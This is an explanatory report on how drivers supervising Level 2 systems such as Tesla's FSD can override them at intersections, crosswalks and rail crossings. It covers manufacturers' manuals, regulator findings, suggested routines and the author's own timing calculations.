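# Human override of driver-assistance systems at intersections, crosswalks and rail crossings: the advice and the evidence that it works

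## What the supervising driver is responsible for, and why these three places are hard

Several carmakers now sell driver-assistance systems that steer, brake and turn a car through city streets while a human driver supervises. The driver's job is to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. Suppose the car approaches a red light and does not slow. No alarm sounds, and the dashboard display may show the signal in the wrong colour. If the driver brakes in time, the car stops at the line. Otherwise it enters the path of drivers who have a green light and no reason to expect it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has opened an investigation of Tesla. The opening notice, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists six crashes in which a car under the control of Tesla's system had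 entered an intersection against a red light.

### Who is driving

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system both steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for what the car does. In a one-page chart of the levels, SAE International (2021) tells drivers that "you must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety". At Level 3 the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the human has to drive only when the system requests it. Until then the driver may read or watch a film, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts*. A driverless service needs no driver in the car. Tesla's Cybercab, in commercial use in Austin, Texas, since September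 2026, has no permanently attached brake pedal or steering wheel, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

A car's automation level depends on how the driving is divided between the driver and the system, not on how much the car can do. EVKX's *Automated-Driving Systems in the Real World*, a guide to current products, separates motorway systems from "point-to-point" systems, which follow a navigation route through city streets, including turns and traffic lights. Both are Level 2 as long as the driver has to supervise continuously. Extending a Level 2 system from the motorway to the city therefore makes supervision harder but doesn't change the driver's legal position. The driver "remains fully responsible at all times", in NHTSA's words. That includes obeying traffic law, so the driver is responsible if the car runs a red light.

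Level 3 would relieve the driver of some of this responsibility, but so far it has offered little at intersections. Mercedes-Benz limited its Level 3 system to highways in certain US states, according to the market-research firm S&P Global. S&P Global (2026) calls BMW's Level 3 system a "former" product, and BMW now offers hands-off motorway driving at Level 2 for a fraction of the cost.

### Two ways back to human control

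Control can return to the driver of a Level 2 car in two ways. The driver can override the system unprompted, which means giving any input (brake, steering, accelerator or cancel button) that replaces or changes what the system is doing. Or the system can issue a takeover request, a warning to resume control.

According to the owner's manual for Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, when the system cannot steer, a chime sounds and a message tells the driver to take over at once. The driver can also end the system's control at any time by pressing the brake, pressing a button on the steering wheel or turning the wheel. A disengagement is any case in which the system stops controlling the car, whether the driver or the system caused it. Pressing the accelerator overrides the system without a disengagement, because the car goes faster while the system stays on.

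The same car also gives warnings that drivers could easily confuse with takeover requests. These come from driver monitoring, which uses cameras or wheel sensors to check whether the driver is attentive. They depend on the driver's eyes and hands, not on whether the system has identified the traffic light correctly. A driver who is looking straight ahead with hands off the wheel, but hasn't noticed that the car should be slowing, may get no warning.

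The system can request a takeover only if it detects its own trouble. It can detect a blocked camera, but if it classifies a red light as green, nothing triggers a warning. This is a silent failure, an error in which the system requests no takeover and the car keeps driving as if nothing were wrong. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to two stages of the system's work. The system may fail to detect the hazard, or it may plan a path that runs into it.

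Wang and colleagues think silent failures are probably more common in Level 2 cars than failures that come with a request to take over, and more dangerous. Their judgement is not based on a count, but complaints to NHTSA fit it: some Tesla drivers alleged that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do as it neared a red light. If the judgement is right, the unprompted override is the kind that matters most at intersections, crosswalks and rail crossings. The driver has to notice the error, decide that it is an error, and act within the time budget, which is the seconds between the first sign of a problem and the last moment the driver can prevent the incident.

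As Wang and colleagues point out, most research on handing control back to drivers starts from a takeover request and asks how to word, time or deliver it. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers' readiness to take over, describes alerts that adapt to the driver's mental state and improve the takeover. Those results are useful for Level 3 but apply poorly when the system misses a red light, because there is no alert to improve.

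Experimenters can stage silent failures. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) used a simulated Level 2 car programmed to follow a path towards a side collision with a motorcycle. This happened in every trial with automation, and only the driver could prevent the crash. The researchers told participants beforehand that the system might misdetect objects and that they would need to step in, whereas an owner gets no such reminder on a commute that has been uneventful hundreds of times.

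### What each place demands

At an intersection, the driver has at least four things to check: the signal, who has right of way, what is coming from the side, and whether the car is in the correct lane for its next move. The system can get any one of these wrong separately. NHTSA's notice covers cars that ran red lights, went straight from a turn-only lane, turned from a lane meant for going straight, or entered the opposing lanes during or after a turn. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then moved off while the light was still red. This error is hard to supervise because the stop seems to show that the system has detected the light, so the driver might reasonably relax just before the car moves.

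People driving for themselves know whether they are about to brake, but a supervising driver on the approach has to infer from the car's motion whether it will. For a while, a car that is going to brake late looks exactly like one that is not going to brake at all. A driver who overrides early will therefore often do so when the system would have coped, while one who waits for certainty uses up the time available to intervene.

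At junctions without a signal, the check for cross traffic matters most. Wang and colleagues built six situations for their driving simulator, including a left turn at an unsignalled junction where trees and fences block the view. The obstruction comes into sight about 50 metres away and is the only clue that a car may be coming from the side.

At a crosswalk, the driver also has to judge what a person intends to do. A pedestrian at the kerb may be about to cross, waiting for a friend or reading a phone, and the right response depends on which. Unlike the colour of a traffic light, intention isn't directly visible, so drivers guess it from posture and gaze. City-street systems now respond to similar cues, at least some of the time. *Riding Along with Mercedes and its in-city driver assistance system* (Baldwin, 2026) describes a demonstration ride in San Francisco on which the Mercedes moved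 over slightly when a pedestrian in the middle of a block seemed about to step into the street. In such a moment, the supervising driver has to judge the pedestrian, and then judge whether the car's small movement means that the system is handling the situation.

Often the pedestrian is out of sight. Wang and colleagues distinguish visible hazards from "invisible" ones, which start out hidden and which a driver can only anticipate from context. In one of their scenes a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked vehicle, and in another from behind an advertising board on a bend. The parked vehicle is visible from about 70 metres and the board from about 60, but the person appears only on stepping out. Hidden hazards call for earlier prediction and a wider visual search. In practice the driver has to treat the parked car itself as the first sign of a problem, at a point when the system has done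 nothing wrong. (These scenes are on open stretches of road. The one pedestrian in the set who crosses at a signalled intersection does so in plain view, against the red.)

Rail crossings, where a road crosses railway tracks at the same level, leave the least room to recover from a mistake. When a car strays into an intersection, other drivers can sometimes brake or steer around it. A train cannot steer, and it usually cannot stop in time once its driver sees a car on the tracks, so the car has to avoid the collision. Some crossings are active, with lights or gates, and others are passive, with only signs. At a passive crossing, the system has no signal to respond to, so somebody has to look along the tracks for a train.

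The driver also has to guard against two opposite errors. In the first, the car fails to stop before the tracks, and the driver has to brake. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla owner's report from August 2026 that the car did this at an active crossing and nearly drove into a train. In the second, the car stops on the tracks. This can happen during ordinary car-following, when the car moves forward with the queue and then stops at a correct distance from the vehicle in front, but on the rails. A habit of braking whenever something feels wrong works well at a red light, but here it makes matters worse. The driver has to hold the car back before the crossing until there is room on the far side, even when no train is in sight and the system is behaving normally, or else get it off the tracks by accelerating or steering.

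The recorded evidence is uneven across the three places. NHTSA's notice is mostly about intersections. It names rail crossings as another setting where the same behaviour may arise, but does not mention crosswalks. Wang and colleagues' simulator scenes include junctions and pedestrians but no railway.

### From highways to city streets

Early Level 2 systems were not meant to encounter any of this. In 2016, Joshua Brown died while using Tesla's Autopilot on a highway with crossing traffic. CNNMoney then reported that the Model S manual restricted automatic steering to highways without intersections. The software did not enforce the restriction on that road, so the driver was also responsible for keeping the system away from intersections.

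Tesla's cars first responded to traffic lights and stop signs in 2020. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving traffic light and stop-sign interaction explained in leaked manual* reports that when the car detected a light, it slowed and displayed a red line where it would stop, even if the light was green. To continue, the driver had to press the gear lever or briefly press the accelerator. Tesla listed rail crossings and "crosswalk systems" among the feature's limitations.

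That design must have been tiresome to use, but as long as the car detected the intersection, it stopped if the driver did nothing. With today's city-street systems, if the driver does nothing, the car carries out the system's decision, which is usually right. So instead of giving the car permission to go, the driver now has to override it when it is wrong, which works only if the driver notices that an override is needed.

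These systems are now in wide use. Tesla (2026) reported 0.95 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.48 million a year later. Stumpf, in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*, reports that the figure was 1.74 million by the third quarter of 2026, and that 75% of new Teslas delivered in North America came with the software, up from 55% one quarter earlier. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants*, points out that the total includes people who bought the software outright. The total is a fair guide to how many drivers have access to FSD, but it doesn't measure how much they use it.

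Tesla has called the same product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe since October 2026, after Germany objected that the old name was misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The American name has not changed.

The Netherlands and nearly a dozen other European countries have approved Tesla's assisted driving software nationally, and EU member states are due to vote on it on 15 December. A rejection would cancel those approvals, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France and Germany had pressed Tesla over speed and driver monitoring, and Tesla tightened the monitoring in response. On 4 December, Tesla began sending the software to some cars in China.

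Among other makers selling in the United States, Mercedes-Benz comes closest. GreenCars' *State of self driving in 2026 and beyond* groups its new system with Tesla's as one that works on city streets and may stop by itself at red lights and stop signs. In October 2026, Rivian opened a supervised system called Point to Point to a limited number of invited owners in two states. According to Potter's *Rivian Begins Invite-Only Rollout Of Its New Self-Driving Tech*, it handles turns and surface streets along a planned route, and Rivian plans a wider rollout in 2027. BMW offers hands-off driving on motorways and some urban functions, such as traffic-light recognition, according to S&P Global.

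General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise remain highway systems. *The Best Self-Driving Cars of 2026*, a guide from the car-auction company ACV Auctions, describes BlueCruise as hands-free only on pre-mapped highways, and GreenCars notes that hands-free highway systems generally do not respond to traffic signals. According to S&P Global, most makers have been cautious about leaving the highway because city traffic is so unpredictable. Drivers using highway systems have a simpler job in one respect, because they can assume they must stop for every red light themselves, whereas a driver using a city-street system has usually watched the car stop at all the previous ones.

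## What drivers are told to do

Tesla tells drivers not to count on the car to stop at a red light, even if it has stopped at others before. Its owner's manual for FSD warns them never to "make assumptions and predict when and where" the car will stop or continue through an intersection, because its behaviour may seem inconsistent to the driver. Tesla says drivers must decide whether to stop or go, and never depend on the system to judge when either is safe.

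Drivers can't follow this instruction literally, because intervening in time requires predicting whether the car is about to brake. A more workable reading is that drivers should make their own decision first and then check the car against it. At a red light, a driver would decide to stop based only on the light, then watch whether the car slows. This takes about the same mental work as ordinary driving, plus the comparison. The driver saves mostly the physical work of moving the pedals and the wheel.

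Tesla cautions that the car's display may leave out objects and signals that the system is taking into account. If a pedestrian doesn't appear on the screen, the driver can't tell from it whether the system has detected them.

Tesla says drivers may override its driver-assistance system at any time if they are "uncomfortable or uncertain about the system's intended course of action", so they don't need to be sure that the car is making a mistake. Tesla also asks drivers to be ready to act immediately around blind corners, when crossing intersections and in narrow spaces. If the car needs help, it asks them to disengage the system as soon as they safely can.

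Tesla recommends practising disengagement somewhere safe, without other road users, but doesn't describe an exercise. In an empty car park, a driver could learn how hard to turn the wheel to disengage the system, and what the car does in the second afterwards. This would train the hand and foot movements, but not the ability to recognise that the car has missed a red light, which nobody can safely rehearse on a public road.

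In its April 2025 US manual, Tesla required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, but in the 2026 edition it asks only that they stay attentive and ready to take over. In the edition for the Netherlands, it requires drivers to keep their hands free of other objects, and makes new users watch a video and pass a short quiz before the system will start. Tesla does not say in any of these editions where drivers should keep their right foot, although braking is the right response to most of the errors that matter at a red light.

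Tesla has also given drivers a small reason not to override. In the manual, it calls disengagements by the driver "expected" and does not count them as misuse. But according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, the car now displays the distance driven without an intervention and the driver's longest "intervention-free streak", which a driver ends by braking when in doubt. After a takeover, Tesla also invites the driver to choose a reason on the main screen, but a driver who has just braked in the middle of a junction would do better to ignore this. Other release notes, on Teslascope, include the instruction "Do not become complacent". Complacency means checking a system less because it has usually worked.

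### What each control does

Drivers can end FSD's control by braking, pressing the steering-wheel button or turning the wheel. Braking also slows the car, so it suits a red light that the system has missed. The button only returns control to the driver. Turning the wheel suits a car that is heading into the wrong lane, but the driver then has to manage the speed too. Similarly, a driver who brakes halfway through a left turn has to finish steering the turn.

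Tesla's US manual of May 2026 lists cancelling the turn signal as one way to cancel a turn. In a July edition for Puerto Rico, Tesla warns that this may not work once the turn has begun, and tells drivers to use the steering wheel or other controls instead.

FSD also disengages without the driver choosing to end it, for example if a camera becomes obscured, the driver unfastens the seat belt, or automatic emergency braking intervenes. Emergency braking is a separate safety function that brakes hard when the car detects an imminent collision. If it brakes for a pedestrian while FSD is driving, the driver has to take over when the braking ends.

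A driver can cancel emergency braking by accident. Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist* lists actions that end the braking, including turning the wheel sharply, accelerating hard, and pressing and then releasing the brake pedal. A startled driver might well press the brake briefly and let go, so holding the pedal down is the safer habit.

In September 2026, Tesla announced Automatic Collision Evasion, which can turn FSD on while a human is driving if a crash looks imminent and braking may not be enough. According to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*, FSD may also switch itself on if its software classifies the driver as heavily distracted or as having disengaged FSD by accident. A brief, hesitant override may resemble an accidental one, so drivers have reason to brake or steer firmly and keep control afterwards.

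Gear Live's *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026), relaying the site Not a Tesla App, reports that during an evasive manoeuvre the accelerator does nothing, the brake slows the car further without cancelling the manoeuvre, and only forceful steering against the car cancels it. According to Notebookcheck, the system intervenes only on a divided highway, below 85 mph, with no pedestrians or cyclists nearby. It should therefore not begin an evasion at a crosswalk with people on it, but it could at an intersection, since some divided highways have them.

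The same movement can thus have three different effects in one car:

| Driver's input | FSD driving normally | During automatic emergency braking | During Automatic Collision Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Ends FSD's control and slows the car | Pressing and releasing it cancels the braking | Slows the car more but does not cancel the manoeuvre |
| Steering wheel | Turning it ends FSD's control | Turning it sharply cancels the braking | Steering hard against the car cancels the manoeuvre |
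| Accelerator | Car speeds up and FSD stays on | Pressing it hard cancels the braking | No effect |

In other makers' cars, steering often doesn't switch the system off. GM's *Super Cruise 101* explains that a driver can steer to one side of the lane, perhaps to avoid a pothole, and the system then resumes steering by itself. Ford calls its approach "collaborative", and its *Designed for Trust* (2026) explains that drivers can steer within the lane or accelerate to pass another vehicle without switching BlueCruise off. Someone who moves from a Tesla to a Ford could therefore swerve around an obstacle and wrongly assume that the system has switched off.

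Braking ends the system's control in all three makers' cars. Cadillac, a GM brand, also lists the Super Cruise button as a way to disengage, and Ford also lists two steering-wheel buttons. Baldwin reports that taking over from the Mercedes city system by steering requires no more force than ordinary steering, whereas many Level 2 cars resist the driver's steering.

### The accelerator

Tesla's advice about the accelerator is harder to follow. Tesla warns that in rare cases FSD may not slow, stop or set off again as it should at a traffic light or stop sign. In the next sentence, it says drivers may "assist the system by lightly applying the accelerator", or override it.

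The warning combines opposite problems. Pressing the accelerator lightly makes sense if the car has stopped properly and then fails to move off, but it would increase the danger if the car is failing to slow for a red light. Tesla presumably means the advice for a hesitating car, and most drivers would read it that way, but the manual doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

The Dutch edition also invites drivers to press the accelerator, but it warns that if they do so while FSD is on, the car may not brake for obstacles, hold its lane in a turn, obey traffic controls or yield to pedestrians. The US pages on FSD contain the invitation but do not list these risks. Tesla has not suggested that the pedal works differently in the two markets, so the same risks probably apply to American drivers.

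The two pieces of advice are compatible if the press counts as the driver's own decision to go. By pressing, the driver takes over checking for red lights, obstacles and people while the system keeps steering, which is an awkward way to divide the work. The car may also have stopped for a good reason that the driver has missed, such as a pedestrian hidden behind the windscreen pillar, and pressing would then override a correct stop. The manual permits the driver to disengage the system at any time, and driving through the junction by hand is simpler because the driver then knows who is responsible for what.

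Tesla's older traffic-light feature, which stops the car unless the driver confirms, may add to the confusion. It works with cruise control or with Autosteer, the company's basic lane-keeping system. The Canadian edition of Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a brief press of the accelerator as permission to proceed. The car ignores a press made before it has stopped at a stop sign, and it may still stop if the light changes before it enters the junction. A driver used to this feature might expect the same protection from FSD, but the Dutch warning gives no reason to expect it.

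### What Tesla's lists of limitations leave out

Tesla's warnings about FSD cover crosswalks and some intersections but not rail crossings. The US edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* gives examples of situations in which the driver may need to step in, including interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, multi-lane turns, and "unprotected" turns (those where no signal holds other traffic back) with fast cross traffic. The list omits red lights, but the warning about failing to stop for them is on the main FSD page.

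The Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the system may not detect pedestrians or react to them properly, may not follow traffic controls, and may not choose the right lane. It also tells drivers that the lack of an attention warning does not mean they can safely stop paying attention.

Tesla doesn't mention rail crossings on any of these pages or in the main FSD instructions for the United States, Puerto Rico or the Netherlands. The Dutch warning about traffic controls might cover the flashing lights at an active crossing, but it wouldn't help at a passive one. Baio (2025), in *Tesla self-driving function fails at some railroad crossings, drivers warn*, reported that dozens of owners described near misses. Tesla calls its US list "only a fraction" of the situations that can cause trouble, so the omission gives drivers no reason to assume that the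 system handles rail crossings safely.

Tesla still warns, as it did in 2020, that its older traffic-light feature "may or may not stop" at railroad crossings or at crosswalk systems. The warning is in the manual page for that feature, *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, which an FSD user has little reason to read, since turning FSD on makes cruise control and Autosteer unavailable. In the Canadian edition, Tesla confusingly lists FSD among the modes in which the feature displays its messages, but not among the conditions under which the feature works as described. An Icelandic edition doesn't mention FSD at all.

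The page for the older feature is also more useful than the FSD pages on several details of intersections and crosswalks. The car may miss a signal behind a tree, a large vehicle or the brow of a hill, and Tesla tells drivers never to assume that the car can see a light because they can. At a crosswalk, the car's response depends on whether there is a traffic light and whether the cameras detect somebody crossing, so Tesla tells drivers to "pay particular attention" and be prepared to take over. This advice is sensible for FSD users too, though Tesla wrote it for a different feature.

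For Autosteer alone, the rule about crosswalks is stricter. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* tells drivers not to use it where pedestrians or cyclists may be present, which would exclude almost every street with a crosswalk. Yet Tesla's traffic-light page explains how a car with Autosteer on will behave at crosswalks. Following the stricter instruction is safer.

### How other makers divide the work

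General Motors' Super Cruise works on some highways that have a few intersections. *About Super Cruise*, from the General Motors brand GMC, states that the car will alert the driver to take back control at railroad crossings, pedestrian crossings, stoplights and stop signs. GMC also tells drivers that they are responsible for stopping for crossing traffic or a traffic light.

GMC describes an intersection alert that relies on a high-precision map, so the car can warn the driver even if it fails to recognise a red light. The driver can also get the alert when approaching a green light, and might find that tiresome. An error in the map could leave the driver without a warning, and GMC tells drivers to be ready even when no prompt comes. GMC also warns that Super Cruise cannot steer to avoid pedestrians and is not a crash avoidance system.

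Ford has fewer hazards to warn about because BlueCruise works hands-free only on controlled-access highways. Ford lists poor weather, bad lane markings, construction zones and sharp curves among the system's limitations, but not traffic lights, pedestrians or rail crossings. A driver should rarely meet any of those while BlueCruise is steering. The risk comes at the exit, where the ramp may end at a red light. Ford says the system notifies the driver and hands back control when the car leaves the mapped highway, so the driver is responsible for responding to that light. The same omission is harder to defend in Tesla's case, since the US manual lets drivers use FSD on any type of road.

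Rivian's Universal Hands-Free works on more than 3.5 million miles of road, including surface streets with visible lane lines, but it "will not stop or slow down for traffic lights or stop signs" (O'Kane, 2025, *Rivian rolls out new ‘Universal Hands-Free’ driving feature*). *Rivian Universal Hands-Free Is Rolling Out in 2025.46*, on the unofficial owners' site RivianTrackr, says the driver has to brake. An owner who also has Point to Point, Rivian's newer route-following system, needs to know which of the two is on before reaching a junction.

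### Rules that apply to any car

Ordinary traffic rules apply in a Level 2 car. At a rail crossing, the most important rule is to stay off the tracks until there is room for the whole car on the far side, even if the system would follow the queue onto the tracks.

If the car stops on the tracks and can still move, the driver should drive it off. *Watch Tesla FSD Get Confused And Stop On Railroad Tracks* (Nedelea, 2024) describes a video in which a Model 3 stopped on the tracks and its driver took over and accelerated clear. Tesla's safety functions might hinder this. Below 10 mph, a Tesla that detects an object directly ahead may reduce its motor power, although in Tesla's example the car still moves forward. Accelerating hard cancels emergency braking.

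If the car won't move on a rail crossing, the usual rail-safety advice is to get everyone out and well away from the rails at once, even if no train is in sight. If a train is coming, people should move towards it at an angle away from the track, because the collision will throw debris in the direction the train is travelling. In the United States, they should then call the emergency number on the blue sign at the crossing, or 911. This advice applies to any stalled car, and Tesla's FSD pages contain no equivalent.

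### A routine for each place

In the tables below, "inferred" marks a step that no manufacturer tells drivers to take, but that follows from the warnings or from the errors described earlier. "General rule" marks ordinary road or rail-safety advice.

**Intersections**

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the signal, signs and lane arrows, and decide whether the car should stop or go. | Tesla |
| 2. Rest the right foot over the brake, without pressing it. | Inferred |
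| 3. Pick a point by which the car should be slowing. If it isn't, brake. | Inferred from Tesla's advice to override when uncertain |
| 4. Check for cross traffic before entering, even on green. | General rule |
| 5. At a red light, keep the foot over the brake after the car has stopped, in case it moves off early. | Inferred from the crashes in NHTSA's notice |
| 6. If the car turns into the wrong lane, correct it with the steering wheel and don't rely on the turn signal. | Tesla |
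| 7. If the car hesitates, check the signal and look for people, then disengage and drive through. | Inferred; Tesla also permits a light press of the accelerator |

**Crosswalks**

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Look for people near the crosswalk, and for parked vehicles or signs that could hide someone. | Tesla asks for attention to pedestrians; the search for hiding places is inferred |
| 2. Rest the right foot over the brake before the car reaches the crosswalk. | Inferred |
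| 3. If someone may step out and the car isn't slowing, brake without waiting to see what it does. | Inferred from Tesla's advice to override when uncertain |
| 4. If the car stops for no obvious reason, look for a pedestrian before touching the accelerator. | Inferred from Tesla's Dutch warning |
| 5. If emergency braking begins, hold the brake down until the danger has passed. | Inferred from Tesla's list of what cancels it |

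**Rail crossings**

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Disengage well before the tracks and drive across by hand. | Inferred for FSD; GMC has Super Cruise alert drivers to take back control |
| 2. Stop for flashing lights, a moving gate or an approaching train. At a passive crossing, look and listen in both directions. | General rule |
| 3. Wait until the whole car will fit on the far side. | General rule |
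| 4. If the car stops on the tracks but can move, accelerate or steer clear, and keep going until the whole car is off the crossing. | Inferred; the driver in Nedelea's account accelerated clear |
| 5. If it doesn't move at once, get everyone out and away from the tracks, then call the emergency number. | General rule |

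## What timing calculations and theories of attention predict

The routine for intersections asks drivers to pick a point by which the car should be slowing, and to brake if it isn't. On a slow street, a driver who waits until the place where the car would normally start to brake usually can't stop at the line.

### How long a driver can wait at a red light

Suppose a car approaches a red light at speed v and normally slows at a steady rate a. To stop at the line, it has to start braking at a distance of v²/2a. If it doesn't, the driver can still stop by braking harder, at rate b, which needs only v²/2b. At speed v, the car covers the difference between those distances in (v/2)(1/a − 1/b) seconds. Out of that, the driver needs a reaction time, t, to notice the problem and press the brake. What remains is the spare time:

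spare time = (v/2)(1/a − 1/b) − t

A positive result is the number of seconds the driver can wait after the normal braking point before starting to react. A negative result means the driver has to start reacting before the car reaches that point, when it hasn't yet done anything wrong. The formula and the results below are this report's own calculations, not published findings, although the main inputs come from published measurements.

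If a is 3 m/s² (the car loses about 7 mph every second), b is 7 m/s² and t is 1.5 seconds, the spare time is about +0.4 seconds at 45 mph, zero at 35 mph and −0.4 seconds at 25 mph. Slower cars leave less spare time because a gentle stop and a hard stop must begin closer together in time at lower speeds, while the driver's reaction time stays the same.

The value of a comes from traffic engineering. McGee, Moriarty and colleagues (2011), in *Guidelines for Timing Yellow and Red Intervals at Signalized Intersections*, filmed more than 80 approaches to traffic signals in five US states and confirmed 10 ft/s² (3 m/s²) as the braking rate to assume for drivers who stop on yellow. A car nearing a light that has been red for some time can brake more gently. If it normally slows at 2 m/s², the spare time at 25 mph rises from −0.4 to +0.5 seconds. A system that habitually brakes late is therefore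 harder to supervise than one that brakes early, because it removes the driver's spare time even when it works.

*Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) gives values for t and b from crashes and near-crashes in a project that recorded more than 3,400 American drivers. Reaction times averaged 1.3 seconds, and one driver in ten took longer than 2.2 seconds. On urban and low-speed roads, braking averaged about 7 m/s², but one driver in ten braked at 4.6 m/s² or less. The paper also lists other recordings of everyday driving, in which braking averaged only 2.5 to 4.3 m/s², so 7 may be generous.

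The table varies both values and keeps a at 3 m/s². The 0.7 seconds in the top row is typical of test-track drivers who knew an obstacle was coming. The bottom row uses the cautious values in *Sight Distance*, from the Texas Department of Transportation's road design guidance.

| Driver | t (s) | b (m/s²) | Spare time at 25 mph | At 35 mph | At 45 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the failure | 0.7 | 7 | +0.4 s | +0.8 s | +1.2 s |
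| Average reaction | 1.3 | 7 | −0.2 s | +0.2 s | +0.6 s |
| Main example | 1.5 | 7 | −0.4 s | 0.0 s | +0.4 s |
| Slow reaction | 2.2 | 7 | −1.1 s | −0.7 s | −0.3 s |
| Weak braking | 1.5 | 4.6 | −0.9 s | −0.6 s | −0.3 s |
| Road designers' assumption | 2.5 | 3.4 | −2.3 s | −2.2 s | −2.1 s |

At 25 mph, only a driver who expects the failure has time to spare. This supports keeping a foot over the brake, which saves the time needed to move it there, and Tesla's advice to override the system even when merely uncertain.

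A supervising driver's reaction time is probably longer than these figures suggest. The drivers in the recordings were driving manually and reacting to an event, whereas a supervisor has to notice that the car isn't braking, which has no clear beginning. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than in manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives an average of 2.72 seconds for studies of takeover requests, but those drivers had an alarm to respond to and many were busy with something else.

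If the spare time is negative, the car overshoots the line but doesn't necessarily crash. The overshoot is the time shortfall multiplied by the approach speed. In the main example at 25 mph, the car crosses the line at about 18 mph and stops 5 metres past it, probably on the crosswalk but perhaps short of the cross traffic. At 45 mph, a driver who reacts slowly and brakes weakly crosses the line at 31 mph and stops 21 metres past it, well inside most junctions.

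When a car runs a red light, the chance that someone is in its path depends partly on how long the light has been red. McGee and colleagues found that the first driver in a waiting queue needs about 4.1 seconds after the light turns green to reach the nearest point of conflict. The junction may therefore be empty when a car enters just after its light turns red. If the light has been red for half a minute, cross traffic may be passing at full speed.

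A yellow light makes the system harder to judge. The University of Idaho's *The Theoretical Basis of the Yellow and Red Clearance Intervals* gives an example in which a driver at 35 mph can stop comfortably only if the car is at least 184 feet (56 metres) from the intersection when the light changes. When human drivers are roughly 2.5 to 5.5 seconds from the line, some stop and others continue. If a Level 2 car continues in that range, its driver can't tell whether the system has missed the light or made a reasonable choice. Braking late could leave the car stopped in the intersection.

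The driver has a better chance of intervening in time when the car stops for a red light and then sets off too early, as in some of the crashes in NHTSA's notice. The difficulty in this case is almost entirely in paying attention. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and the driver starts braking after 1.5 seconds, it stops about 3 metres past the line. If the driver takes four seconds, perhaps because they used the stop to look at a phone, it ends up about 20 metres past the line.

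### A pedestrian behind a parked car

When someone steps out from behind a parked car, the driver has no normal braking point to wait for. At 25 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 26 metres, a distance the car would cover in 2.3 seconds without braking. If the person appears 26 metres ahead, this driver just avoids a collision. A driver who first waits half a second to see whether the system will respond hits the person at about 20 mph.

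The person will often be closer. Someone walking at 1.1 metres per second who emerges a metre from the car's path will be in it within a second, before the average driver has touched the brake. An override can't prevent that collision, although automatic emergency braking, which this calculation leaves out, might reduce its force. A lower speed would help more, because at 15 mph the stopping distance falls to 13 metres, or 8 if the driver expects trouble and reacts in 0.7 seconds.

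The remaining cue is the parked car. If it comes into view about 70 metres away, as in Wang and colleagues' simulator scene, a driver at 25 mph has about four seconds before they must start reacting to stop short of it. But most parked cars hide nobody, and braking ends FSD's control, so a driver who braked for each one would drive much of an ordinary residential street by hand.

### Rail crossings

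The US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires an active crossing to give at least 20 seconds of warning before a through train arrives. The gate may not start to descend until the lights have flashed for three seconds, and it must be horizontal at least five seconds before the train reaches the crossing. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the same times in its national manual of signs and signals. FHWA's *Traffic Control for Railroad and Light Rail Transit Grade Crossings* (2023) allows less than 20 seconds only where all trains run below 20 mph and someone on the ground is stopping traffic.

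The 20 seconds until the train arrives is little guide to how long a driver can wait for the car to brake, which depends on the car's speed and distance from the stop line, as at a red light. But an overshoot is more dangerous at a rail crossing. The 5-metre overshoot at 25 mph in the main example might do no harm at a road junction. If a crossing's stop line is 5 metres from the nearest rail, the same overshoot leaves the front of the car at the rail, where a train would hit it because trains are wider than their tracks.

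The 20 seconds does help a driver who is too close to stop when the lights begin to flash. At 25 mph, a car at the last point where it could still stop comfortably needs less than five seconds to clear a single track. Continuing is safe if the road beyond the track is clear, whereas a startled driver who brakes hard may stop on the rails.

Suppose the car has already stopped on the tracks, in a queue, when the warning lights start flashing. If there is room ahead, the driver has time to get clear. Even someone who takes 2.2 seconds to react and then accelerates at a modest 2 m/s² is clear of a single track in about six seconds. If the queue isn't moving, the driver can't escape by accelerating. FHWA recommends linking a traffic light to a crossing with flashing lights if the two are within 200 feet of each other, normally so that the traffic light turns green for the queue when a train approaches.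 The driver then has to move as soon as the car in front does, and take over if the system is slow to respond.

Without such a link, the occupants need the time to get out. If the driver waits ten seconds for the queue to move, everyone has ten seconds left to unbuckle, climb out and get away. If climbing out takes five seconds, they can walk about 5 metres before the train arrives. That is why the advice is to abandon a car that doesn't move at once.

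The warning can also be shorter or longer than planned. According to *Engineered Treatments*, a chapter of FHWA's crossing handbook, some equipment predicts a train's arrival from its speed as it enters the detection circuit, so a train that then accelerates arrives earlier than predicted. When warnings exceed 40 to 50 seconds, a significant number of drivers try to drive around the gates. A supervising driver who decides that the car has stopped for no reason could make the same mistake by pressing the accelerator.

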